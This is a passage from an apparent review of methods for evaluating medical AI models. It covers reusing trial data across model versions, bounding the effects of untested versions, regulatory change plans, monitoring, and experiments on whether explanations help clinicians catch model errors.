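Here E means the average, Y(1) is a woman's outcome with the scan, and Y(f₀(X)) is her outcome under standard care. X stands for her data, and f₂(X) = 1 means that the new model flags her. Some of these women are concordant cases, whom the old model flagged too, and the old trial has already randomised women like them. The others are discordant cases, whom only the new model flags. If c is the concordant share, then:

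Δ = c × (effect in concordant cases) + (1 − c) × (effect in discordant cases)

If the scan prevents 8 advanced cancers per 1,000 concordant women and 3 per 1,000 discordant women, and c is 0.466, the overall effect is 0.466 × 8 + 0.534 × 3, or about 5.3 per 1,000. The old trial provides the estimate for concordant women. The new trial enrols discordant women to estimate the effect for them, and adds concordant women only if the old trial had too few.

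Nercessian and colleagues measured how often real models agree. For each pair of old and new models, they counted how many of the 5% of cases the new model rated riskiest were also in the old model's top 5%.

| New model | Old model | Trained to predict the same thing? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, mammograms | ImgOnly DL | Yes | 46.6% |
| Mirai, mammograms | AI-Density | No | 2.5% |
| S4-ECG, heart tracings | ResNet | Yes | 49.6% |
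| S4-ECG, heart tracings | SEER | No | 14.2% |
| GRU-Full, sepsis | GRU-Dynamic | Yes | 64.8% |
| GRU-Full, sepsis | LSTM-Full | Yes | 52.3% |

Two models that ranked people independently would overlap by 5%, and Mirai and AI-Density, which estimates how dense a breast looks, overlapped less. The paper's summary range of 46% to 65% therefore applies only to models that predict the same outcome. The sepsis figures also count hourly readings, not patients, so they don't directly show how many patients a trial could reuse.

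To see what reuse could save, Nercessian and colleagues simulated a trial of MRI for women whom Mirai flags. They assumed that 2% of these women would develop advanced cancer within three years and that MRI would reduce this by 30%. A conventional trial would need 20,392 women, one in five of whom would have the scan. Reusing records from a finished trial of ImgOnly DL would supply 9,503 of the women, or 46.6%. At $1,500 per scan, this would save about $2.85 million.

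The design saves money more reliably than time. If Mirai flags 5% of women, a conventional trial has to screen about 408,000 to find the 20,392 it needs. The smaller trial still needs 10,889 discordant women, who make up only 2.7% of those screened, so it also has to screen about 408,000. If the supply of flagged women limits recruitment, the smaller trial fills no faster, and it still needs three years of follow-up. Reuse speeds up a trial only if the researchers were short of scanners, staff or money.

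BRIDGE also depends on exchangeability, which means that patients in the same group, given the same treatment, would have had the same outcomes on average in either trial. Nercessian and colleagues offer a checklist for testing this. Researchers should check that the two trials:

- recruited similar patients in similar ways
- defined and measured outcomes identically
- offered the same intervention to flagged patients
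- took place where doctors followed the model equally closely and scanners and laboratories measured the inputs in the same way

Tamoxifen is one example of what could go wrong. If more high-risk women now take this preventive drug, fewer of them will develop cancer than similar women did in the old trial. BRIDGE reuses both arms, so a change that shifts outcomes equally in both largely cancels out, which makes BRIDGE safer than reusing old controls alone. But tamoxifen's effect wouldn't cancel out. If the drug lowered the risk of cancer from 2% to 1.5% and MRI still prevented 30% of cancers, MRI would prevent 4.5 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.

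Luck also carries over from one trial to the next when they share patients. Suppose MRI did nothing, but the first trial succeeded by chance. A second trial with entirely new patients would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding too. If the second trial were the same size and took 46.6% of its patients from the first, the chance would be about 16%. The second trial's error rate is still 2.5% if the first trial's result is ignored, but developers are more likely to build on a model whose first trial succeeded. Regulators might therefore want to see separate results for the newly enrolled women.

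### Judging a version that nobody has tried

*Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) presents a way to calculate a lower and an upper bound for a new version's effect without enrolling anyone new. The method relies on three assumptions, but unlike BRIDGE, it doesn't assume that the same output leads to the same care whichever model produced it. Doctors who have seen many false alarms may respond more slowly to a correct alert, so a patient's outcome can depend on how good the model is as well as on what it recommends.

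Performance monotonicity means that, for the same output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome for the patient. The neutral action is an output, such as no alert, after which doctors behave as they would without the software. Bounded outcomes have a known minimum and maximum, such as a survival rate, which must be between 0% and 100%.

An invented trial of software with an adjustable alert threshold shows how the bounds work. The software raises an alert when the predicted risk exceeds 20%, and the control arm gets no alerts.

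| Predicted risk | Patients | Survive without an alert | Survive with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40% | 100 | 60% | 70% |
| 20% to 40% | 200 | 80% | 84% |
| 10% to 20% | 300 | 90% | never observed |
| Below 10% | 400 | 98% | never observed |

Per 1,000 patients, 882 survive without the software and 900 with it. Suppose the developers want to raise the threshold to 40%. The 200 patients between 20% and 40% would no longer trigger alerts, and the control arm shows that 160 would survive. The 100 patients above 40% would still trigger alerts. Since the new version raises fewer false alarms, doctors should trust it at least as much, so at least 70 of these patients would survive. Adding the 662 survivors from the two lower groups gives at least 892. The new version is therefore better than no software, but the trial can't show whether it is better than the old one, because the total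 could be anywhere from 892 to 922.

Lowering the threshold to 10% is much harder to assess. The 300 patients between 10% and 20% would trigger alerts, which no such patient did in the trial. Because the new version raises more false alarms, doctors might also respond less to alerts for patients above 20%. Under the three assumptions, the number of survivors could be anywhere from 392 to 930. Chen and Oberst prove that no method can narrow these bounds without stronger assumptions, but they also call the bounds pessimistic and say that stronger assumptions may be reasonable. For example, assuming that an alert never leaves a patient worse off than no alert would raise the lower bound to 882.

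The threshold example also shows how the assumptions can fail. Raising a threshold reduces false alarms but makes the model miss more patients, which might make doctors trust it less. Chen and Oberst summarise performance in a single number, so researchers have to decide in advance which of the two errors matters. The assumption of a neutral action fails if doctors take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

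Chen and Oberst recommend testing at least two models with different performance in the same trial, partly to check the assumptions. If both models raise an alert for the same kind of patient and those patients do worse with the better model, monotonicity is false. If neither raises an alert and the outcomes differ, the absence of an alert isn't neutral. A second model with a lower threshold would also fill in the "never observed" cells for more patients. An arm that always raises an alert would fill them all, but it would be useless because doctors would soon ignore its alerts.

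A simulation in the paper compares two untested models. One raises alerts for the most obvious cases, which doctors would usually notice anyway, and predicts the disease correctly for 62.5% of patients. The other raises alerts for less obvious cases and is correct for only 47.5%. Expected survival, calculated from the simulation's published settings, is about 48% with the first and 71% with the second, because an alert helps most when the doctor would otherwise have missed the problem. A developer who released the more accurate model would therefore have chosen the one with lower expected survival. Together, the tested models had raised alerts for every kind of patient that the second model flags, so the lower bound on survival with the second model was higher than survival with any tested model.

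Researchers can't reuse data indefinitely with either BRIDGE or these bounds. Both rely on patients and care staying much as they were in the old trial, and each new version probably overlaps less with the one tested in that trial. The bounds are most useful for deciding which version to test in the next trial.

### Approving changes in advance

US regulators have focused on which changes a company can make without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that a company can submit a plan for future changes along with its device. The plan must describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without submitting each one. A change outside the plan can still require a new submission, according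 to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

A company can fix the procedure for updating a model in advance, instead of fixing the model itself. A plan for a mammogram model might let the company retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that sensitivity on a fixed test set fell by no more than 2 percentage points. It might rule out any change in who reads the images. Researchers could then test the tool and its update procedure together in a trial, and the result would remain relevant for longer than a result about one version.

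Each check should compare the new version with the one tested in the trial. In a hypothetical case where the company compared it only with the previous version, five updates could each lose 2 points of AUC and pass, and the model would have lost 10 points in all. Accuracy is also harder to check because the patients change as well as the model. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* describes these as two axes of change.

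| | Tested on 2025 patients | Tested on 2026 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Version 2 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Version 2 is better than version 1 on current patients and worse on the earlier ones. A company that reported only 0.85 for version 1 in 2025 and 0.84 for version 2 in 2026 would make the two look almost the same. The worse performance on earlier patients may be harmless if that kind of patient has disappeared, but not if those patients return every winter.

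Most AI devices in the United States reached the market without a prospective trial, so a change plan will often preserve a level of accuracy whose benefit to patients nobody has measured. Nercessian and colleagues suggest combining a change plan, which sets out how the model may change, with BRIDGE, which determines how many new patients are needed to test the new version.

An approved update can also arrive in the middle of a trial. Fosset and colleagues advise treating it like any other intercurrent event, such as a doctor never opening an alert, and deciding beforehand how to handle it. Researchers can estimate the effect of the tool, including any updates, by comparing the arms as usual. Or they can estimate what would have happened if version 1 had stayed in place, which requires a statistical model of how patients' conditions and care developed over time. The first estimate is easier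 to defend and closer to what a hospital gets when it buys software with updates.

### Can monitoring replace trials?

Some researchers think the idea of a final result is wrong for software that keeps changing. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that a trial or validation study measures performance at one point in time, and shows little about how errors build up over repeated decisions or how a model behaves as patients change. It proposes ongoing assessment of calibration, downside risk (how bad the bad outcomes are) and cumulative regret (the total loss from decisions that turned out worse than the best available alternative).

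There is a good case for monitoring a model in routine use. Hospitals already collect data on every patient, and monitoring starts on the first day and covers the version in use. It can also catch sudden failures that a finished trial would miss, such as those caused by a laboratory changing the units of a blood test.

Fosset and colleagues propose a cycle in which a team that includes clinicians, statisticians, engineers and a patient representative decides when monitoring should lead to a trial. The team sets limits in advance for calibration, patient outcomes and differences between groups of patients. If a signal crosses a limit, the hospital turns the tool off or returns to an earlier version for the patients affected. The team may then find that an audit of the process is enough, without a trial. In their example, a sepsis model's predictions become unreliable for patients aged 70 or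 over. The hospital turns off alerts for this group and finds that a change in workflow has altered the timing of the data. Engineers then recalibrate the model and test it in silent mode before switching it back on.

Even with these rules, monitoring can't replace trials because it has no comparison group, as Fosset and colleagues point out. Suppose the death rate from sepsis falls from 10% to 9.5% after an update. If a new antibiotic policy introduced that month would have lowered it to 9% on its own, the update is causing one extra death per 200 sepsis patients while the dashboard shows an improvement. Calculating regret has the same problem, because it requires an estimate of how the alternative decision would have turned out.

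Hospitals could add a comparison group to their monitoring. When the recalibrated sepsis model is ready, a network could switch it back on at its hospitals in random order instead of all at once. It could also permanently keep a small, randomly chosen group without the alert. In a network with 20,000 sepsis patients a year, withholding the alert from 10% of them would be enough to detect a difference between death rates of 10% and 8% within a year, with 80% power. The trial would need about three times as many patients as one with equal arms, but 2,000 would go without the alert instead of 3,200.

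Once the alert has been shown to save lives, the 2,000 patients without it would be worse off, and an ethics committee should not allow that to continue. The hospitals could then give this group the last version tested in a trial, while everyone else gets the newest. The comparison would seldom be precise enough to show a small improvement, but it could reveal an update that does serious harm.

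## Does a good trial settle the problem of opacity?

Even the developers of a complex model usually can't say how it arrived at a particular output, and each update replaces one formula that nobody can follow with another. Philosophers and medical researchers disagree about whether doctors still need to know why the model produced each output once a trial has shown that patients do better when their doctors use the tool. Experimenters have recently begun to test how explanations affect clinicians.

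### Why people cannot follow a model

A model can be opaque for several reasons, which have different remedies. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) distinguishes companies' secrecy and users' unfamiliarity with data from the complexity of the model itself. A model can also be opaque because nobody knows why its inputs are connected with the disease. The emergency-admission score described earlier could be opaque in any of the ways shown in the table.

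| Source of opacity | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A company sells a simple points score but does not reveal the points | Publish the score, or show it to a regulator |
| Complexity | A published neural network combines thousands of details from each record in millions of steps | Use a simpler model, or a method that summarises what the network does |
| Unknown link to disease | A published score gives points for a blood protein, and nobody knows why people with more of it go to hospital | Study the biology |

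A trial can test all of these scores because it only compares patients' outcomes, but it does not remove the other drawbacks of secrecy. Outsiders can't look for mistakes such as the swapped labels in the Duke predictors, and a hospital may not know whether it is buying the version that the trial tested. The comparison with drugs does not justify secrecy either, since a drug company must disclose its molecule even if nobody knows how it works.

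Grote distinguishes between not knowing how a complex model works as a whole and not knowing how it produced a particular output. A developer looking for hidden flaws needs to understand the whole model, while a doctor treating a patient mostly wants to understand the output for that patient.

### London's argument

Alex John London's 2019 argument is the best-known case for accepting opaque models. As Ratti and Zuchowski and Grote present it, it has four steps:

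1. Doctors prescribe many drugs although nobody fully understands how they work.
2. Rigorous trials showing that these drugs help patients justify this.
3. Machine-learning models raise the same difficulty, because they learn associations instead of causes, do not rest on a theory of the disease, and are too complex to follow.
4. Doctors are therefore justified in using an opaque model if equally rigorous tests have shown that it helps patients.

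Lithium has been a standard treatment for bipolar disorder for decades, although its mechanism is still uncertain. London calls medical knowledge itself "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Medicine also has good reason to distrust explanations. The faulty cisplatin predictor at Duke, for example, had a plausible mechanism. Evidence-based medicine, the movement that ranks kinds of evidence by how well they guard against bias, puts randomised trials above reasoning from biology because a plausible mechanism is only indirect evidence that a treatment works.

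The argument is a good reply to anyone who would reject every opaque model on principle, but it applies only to models that have passed rigorous tests. Few of the AI devices on the American market have had a trial that measured patients' health. The argument is therefore a reason to run such trials, but it doesn't justify most of the devices doctors already use.

Ratti and Zuchowski use the comparison with cancer research to suggest methods, not to prove that trials will work for machine-learning models. Their example is the physicist George Gamow, who suggested after the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 that biologists treat the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem. His suggestion did not show that DNA was a code, but it gave researchers possible codes to test.

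The method they borrow is Kimmelman and London's intervention ensemble, the drug together with the conditions in which it works. Their equivalent, the "learning ensemble", records the conditions in which a model is reliable. It has three parts:

- boundaries, meaning who can use the model, on what equipment, and with data of what origin and quality
- performance, including the reasons for choosing each accuracy measure, the results in different groups of patients, and how uncertain each output is
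- function, meaning what the output is for, and the evidence that it can serve that purpose

A hospital can compare this record with its own conditions before adopting the model. Ratti and Zuchowski's example of a failure of function is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as unlikely to die. The forecast was accurate, but only because hospitals gave these patients intensive treatment. A hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients who needed that treatment. Ratti and Zuchowski think developers could have avoided the error by documenting that the data reflected existing care, without understanding the model's inner workings.

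They conclude that transparency is "redundant", because researchers can manage an opaque model's risks without making it understandable. One of their own examples suggests that this is too strong. A 2020 study reported that a model could detect 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes in tumour data, with 95% to 100% accuracy. A later team showed that many of the supposed microbial sequences were probably human. One warning sign was that the model relied on microbes that scientists had never found in people, including species from extreme environments. Critics didn't need to follow every step of the calculation to notice this, but they did need to see which microbes the model used.

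### What a trial's average can hide

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) names the two sides of this dispute. On the Validation View, doctors may use an opaque output if the model has passed the tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, they also need an explanation of why the model produced that output. Holm defends the Explanation View, assuming that researchers have already validated the model.

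Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. A heat map colours the parts of a scan that influenced the output most. Another method might attribute 25% of a kidney failure forecast to the patient's age, 20% to high blood pressure and 15% to a raised creatinine level. A language model can write out its reasoning in steps.

One argument for explanations is that a trial reports averages, but a doctor has to judge a single output. The asthma error shows how much an average can hide. In a hypothetical trial of a pneumonia model, 5% of patients have asthma, and doctors who use the model treat those patients less intensively.

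| Patients | In each arm | Deaths without the model | Deaths with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 9,500 | 950 | 760 |
| With asthma | 500 | 25 | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 975 | 860 |

The trial is a success, with 115 fewer deaths, but the model has quadrupled the death rate among people with asthma. An explanation reading "low risk because of asthma" might have made a doctor suspicious.

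A defender of the Validation View can reply that the researchers should have compared the arms separately for patients with asthma. Such comparisons can reveal a weakness without explaining any output. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, examined a model that recommends fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. From the records of 6,928 patients, they estimated that its recommendations were better overall than the doctors' decisions. But the model's advantage was significantly smaller, and may have disappeared, in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

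The reply works only for groups that somebody thinks of checking. If the error affected patients taking an unusual combination of drugs, researchers might not look for it, and the group could be too small to show a difference. Explanations may help here because a doctor who has never heard of the problem can still notice that the tool gave an odd reason. Experiments are needed to find out whether doctors do notice.

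### Shortcuts and changing inputs

A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason. According to Grote, researchers who examined models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays found that many relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such clues can work when the hospitals that supplied the COVID-19 images position patients differently from those that supplied the other images. If the same differences exist in every trial hospital, the trial will not reveal that the model relies on them.

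Heat maps can reveal a shortcut this obvious, and developers can look for it before a trial begins. Supporters of the Validation View can accept this reason for using explanations in the laboratory, but it does not show that every doctor needs a heat map for every patient. Testing the model on images from unrelated hospitals would also expose many shortcuts.

Heat maps have their own weaknesses. Grote describes an experiment that compared a trained network's maps with those of an untrained copy whose settings were random. The maps often looked much the same, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned. Researchers have since found similar problems with medical images.

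Even an accurate map shows doctors only which part of an image influenced the model, not which feature in that part did. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) calls this the interpretability gap. If the map highlights the lower left of a mole and the dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will naturally assume that the model responded to it, but it may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area.

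Holm replies that developers can add text to say which feature mattered. Holm also answers critics who call post hoc explanations false because they simplify, pointing out that scientists explain the behaviour of gases with a law that leaves out many details. A simplified explanation can therefore be a good one. But scientists accept the gas law because it predicts measurements correctly, and an explanation method would have to pass a comparable test.

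Grote also objects that a model's performance transfers less easily than a drug's effect, because a pill contains the same molecule everywhere but a model's inputs vary between hospitals. A hospital can check for this problem by testing the model in silent mode.

The objection has more force when the change has not happened yet. Suppose a model diagnoses COVID-19 partly from loss of smell, and a new variant of the virus seldom affects smell. A hospital that knows which symptoms the model uses can expect trouble as soon as doctors describe the variant, while other hospitals will find out only when the model's accuracy falls. Hospitals need a list of the model's most influential inputs, which developers could supply once, rather than an explanation for each patient.

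### What does a patient need to know?

Holm's main argument is about shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. Holm borrows the example of an opaque model that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor can tell her that the model has proved accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Holm argues that this is not enough for an informed choice, but accepts that validation alone may be sufficient where there is no such shared decision.

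Parts of the woman's question, "why this operation?", can be answered even if the model is opaque. She can learn which outcome the model ranks treatments by, which matters because the operation with the best chance of survival may not be best for someone who cares more about avoiding major surgery. She can also learn how much better the recommended treatment is expected to be and how uncertain that estimate is. A trial comparing the treatments would be the best source for this. Only the question of which of her characteristics led to the recommendation requires an explanation of the model's output.

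That remaining part can matter because, if the recommendation depends on a family history that the hospital recorded wrongly, the patient is the person most likely to notice. Grote nevertheless doubts that patients should have to interpret charts of a model's inputs, and would have the doctor or the consent form explain in general how the model works. An accurate forecast cannot determine the right treatment by itself, as Holm also argues, because the choice depends on what the patient values.

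### Would a simpler model be better?

Some researchers would avoid the dispute by using models that people can follow from the start, such as a short points score or a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Grote thinks such models are unlikely to match neural networks at reading images, and prefers a compromise in which developers build understandable parts into a network.

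Grote's example is a mammography model that radiologists helped to train by marking the edges of breast masses. It compares each new mass with typical examples and shows the doctor the resemblance. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91, and Grote notes that it is unclear how the model compares with an unrestricted network. Grote would still rather have a model whose workings are reasonably well understood and stable than one that usually performs brilliantly but can go badly wrong.

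Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, go further and make interpretability a basic requirement for medical models. In their example from cancer research, a method that grouped genes by biological pathway predicted tumour volume at least as well as more opaque approaches, while using far fewer measurements. The researchers could also see which pathways mattered.

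If a simple model is as accurate as a complex one, there is little reason to choose the complex one. Otherwise the choice depends on how much harm the difference in accuracy would do. In a programme that screens 100,000 women, 600 of whom have cancer, a simple model whose sensitivity is 4 percentage points lower would miss 24 more cancers. Choosing it would require evidence that its clarity prevents at least as much harm in other ways.

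Even a model that everyone understands needs a trial, partly because people can overlook its mistakes. If a points score subtracted points for asthma, somebody would still have to notice and ask why. Grote cites research in which people struggled to spot faults even in fairly simple models because they had too much information to process. A simple forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts if doctors withhold treatment because of it, as could happen with the Manchester score in lung cancer.

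### What happens when clinicians see explanations?

Grote wrote in 2023 that he knew of no study that had tested whether explanations help medical professionals in realistic clinical settings. Experimenters have since produced useful evidence, mostly with stored cases rather than live patients.

One large experiment deliberately included biased models. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' sudden breathing failure. Each clinician judged two cases alone and then six with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a biased one. A biased model might, for example, predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see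 heat maps as well.

Other experiments relied on models' own errors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists judged 16 images of moles and melanomas with a model's diagnosis, then judged the same images again with an explanation that named suspicious features and marked where they were. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a heat map too.

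Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations from the language model GPT-4. They randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups and gave each 20 cases. One group worked alone. The other three groups received either only a diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

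| Experiment | Output alone, compared with no model | Output with explanation, compared with no model | Difference made by the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 | +2.3 |
| Neurosurgeons, heat maps | +5.2 | +6.0 | +0.8 |
| Dermatologists, named and marked features | – | – | +2.8 |
| Radiologists, step-by-step reasoning | +5.0 | +12.2 | +7.2 |
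| Radiologists, list of five diagnoses | +5.0 | +2.5 | −2.5 |

The biased model did far more damage than the explanations repaired. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some heat maps highlighted low bone density, a sign of age, instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Regulators had hoped that doctors would catch such errors by reviewing explanations. The confidence interval for the 2.3-point improvement from explanations ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so heat maps could repair more than half of the damage or make it worse.

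*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy while arguing that transparency can be counterproductive. This is misleading, because accuracy fell by 11.3 points when clinicians saw the biased predictions without explanations. The experiment is evidence that heat maps are a weak safeguard, not that they do harm.

The figures also give an estimate of how often a model can be biased before it stops being useful. If a share s of its outputs is biased, the average change in accuracy without explanations is 2.9 × (1 − s) − 11.3 × s, which is zero when s is about 20%. With explanations, the change is zero when s is about 33%. These estimates are imprecise and assume that clinicians would react the same way if biased outputs were rarer.

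The dermatologists' improvement was statistically significant but amounted to less than half an image per person. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They always saw the explanation second, so a second look at the same images may account for some of the gain. The order of the neurosurgeons' readings raises the same problem, and their small gain from heat maps was not significant.

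Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain. Because radiologists were randomly assigned to groups, this result is more convincing than a comparison of first and second readings. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the model's mistakes, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the model give only weak support for this.

| Format | Share who followed a correct diagnosis | Share who followed a wrong diagnosis |
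|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% to 94% | 30% |
| List of five, first diagnosis | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |

The ranges reflect whether the text that came with the diagnosis was correct. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the answer, but followed correct ones more often. The prompt that produced the reasoning also made GPT-4 slightly more accurate, with 16 of 20 cases right instead of 15. That extra case could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to about 4.5 percentage points if they followed the correct diagnosis nine times in ten and would otherwise have got the case wrong. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right, but not when they looked only at cases that all three formats got right or all got wrong.

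GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists. In that situation, anything that persuades doctors to follow the model more often will improve their accuracy, even if it does not help them spot mistakes. The same persuasion would do harm in a hospital where the model was less accurate than the doctors.

Higher trust is therefore an ambiguous result. Dermatologists in the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues were more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the software more, when it explained its advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from several studies that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to a model's advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. It also describes experiments on skin disease in which explanations made lay people more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced doctors resisted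 it better.

Doctors can sometimes improve on a model's bad advice without an explanation of it. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians complex sepsis cases in which the model's advice was often poor. Those who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the best options, as judged by a panel of five experts, in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the model. When the advice was poor, they often chose a similar but better treatment.

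Physicians who received advice chose the recommended treatment more often than unaided physicians did, and the increase was about the same whether the advice was good or poor. Unaided physicians chose one of the best options in 47.1% of decisions, and the difference from 56.3% was not statistically significant. Showing physicians several options, or options to avoid, did not help them more than a single recommendation, and some complained that conflicting suggestions were frustrating.

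### A trial with planted errors

Researchers could test whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes by randomising clinicians to work without a model, with the model's output, or with the output and an explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used the same three conditions, with only eight clinicians choosing insulin doses.

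Model errors may be too rare, or too hard to identify, to study in ordinary use. Researchers could therefore plant known errors in simulated cases, where no patient can be harmed. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* did this with 21 images of the ear, giving fictitious AI advice that was right for 18 and wrong for 3. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the advice. Participants were already less accurate on the three images with wrong advice before they saw it, and the gap widened afterwards.

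A fuller trial could use stored scans with confirmed diagnoses. Each clinician might read 60 cases, with wrong outputs for 12 of them. Some of these errors would be ordinary misses and false alarms. Others would imitate a model that relies on a shortcut, such as a pen mark or a change of scanner. The real method should generate the explanations for the wrong outputs, because explanations written by the researchers might make the errors too easy or too hard to spot. Results from the arm without a model would show how difficult the same cases are for unaided clinicians.

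The trial would mainly compare how often clinicians follow a wrong output with and without an explanation. By the sample-size formula used for strategy trials, detecting a fall from 30% to 20% takes about 290 responses to planted errors per arm if the responses are independent. If each clinician sees 12 errors and responses from the same clinician have a correlation of 0.1, the number rises to about 610, or 51 clinicians per arm. The trial should draw its errors from a large pool, because if every clinician saw the same 12, the result would depend on those 12 however many clinicians took part.

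Researchers would also have to compare accuracy on correct outputs, since an explanation could help with correct outputs and hurt with incorrect ones, or the reverse.

| | Accuracy when the output is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Overall, if 5% of outputs are wrong | Overall, if 40% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 78% | 60% | 77.1% | 70.8% |
| Output alone | 90% | 40% | 87.5% | 70.0% |
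| Output with explanation | 92% | 35% | 89.2% | 69.2% |

In this example, the explanation mainly makes the model more persuasive. That helps in a hospital where 5% of outputs are wrong, but where 40% are wrong, clinicians would do best without the model. To keep the trial affordable, the planted errors have to be more common than real ones, so the researchers should recalculate the overall result for realistic error rates. Clinicians who see too many errors during the trial may also become more suspicious than they would be at work.

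This trial could show whether a particular type of explanation helps clinicians catch the kinds of error that the researchers planted, and how much time using it takes. It could not show how clinicians would handle errors that nobody had thought of. It also would not establish that the explanation describes what the model actually does, because a false but helpful hint could improve accuracy too. Researchers would have to test that separately, for example by changing the highlighted part of an image and checking whether the output changes.

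Measuring the effect of explanations on patients' health would be much harder. Suppose 8% of patients die when the tool gives only its output, and 7.8% die when it also gives an explanation. A live trial would need nearly 290,000 patients in each arm to detect that difference. A more practical approach is to compare the tool with usual care in a live trial and use simulated cases to choose between forms of explanation.

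Evidence about accuracy can't answer Holm's argument, because a patient may be entitled to reasons even if they don't improve her diagnosis. Researchers could still test part of the argument by comparing real consultations with and without explanations. They could ask patients afterwards whether they understood their options, and check how well their choices matched the priorities they had stated beforehand.
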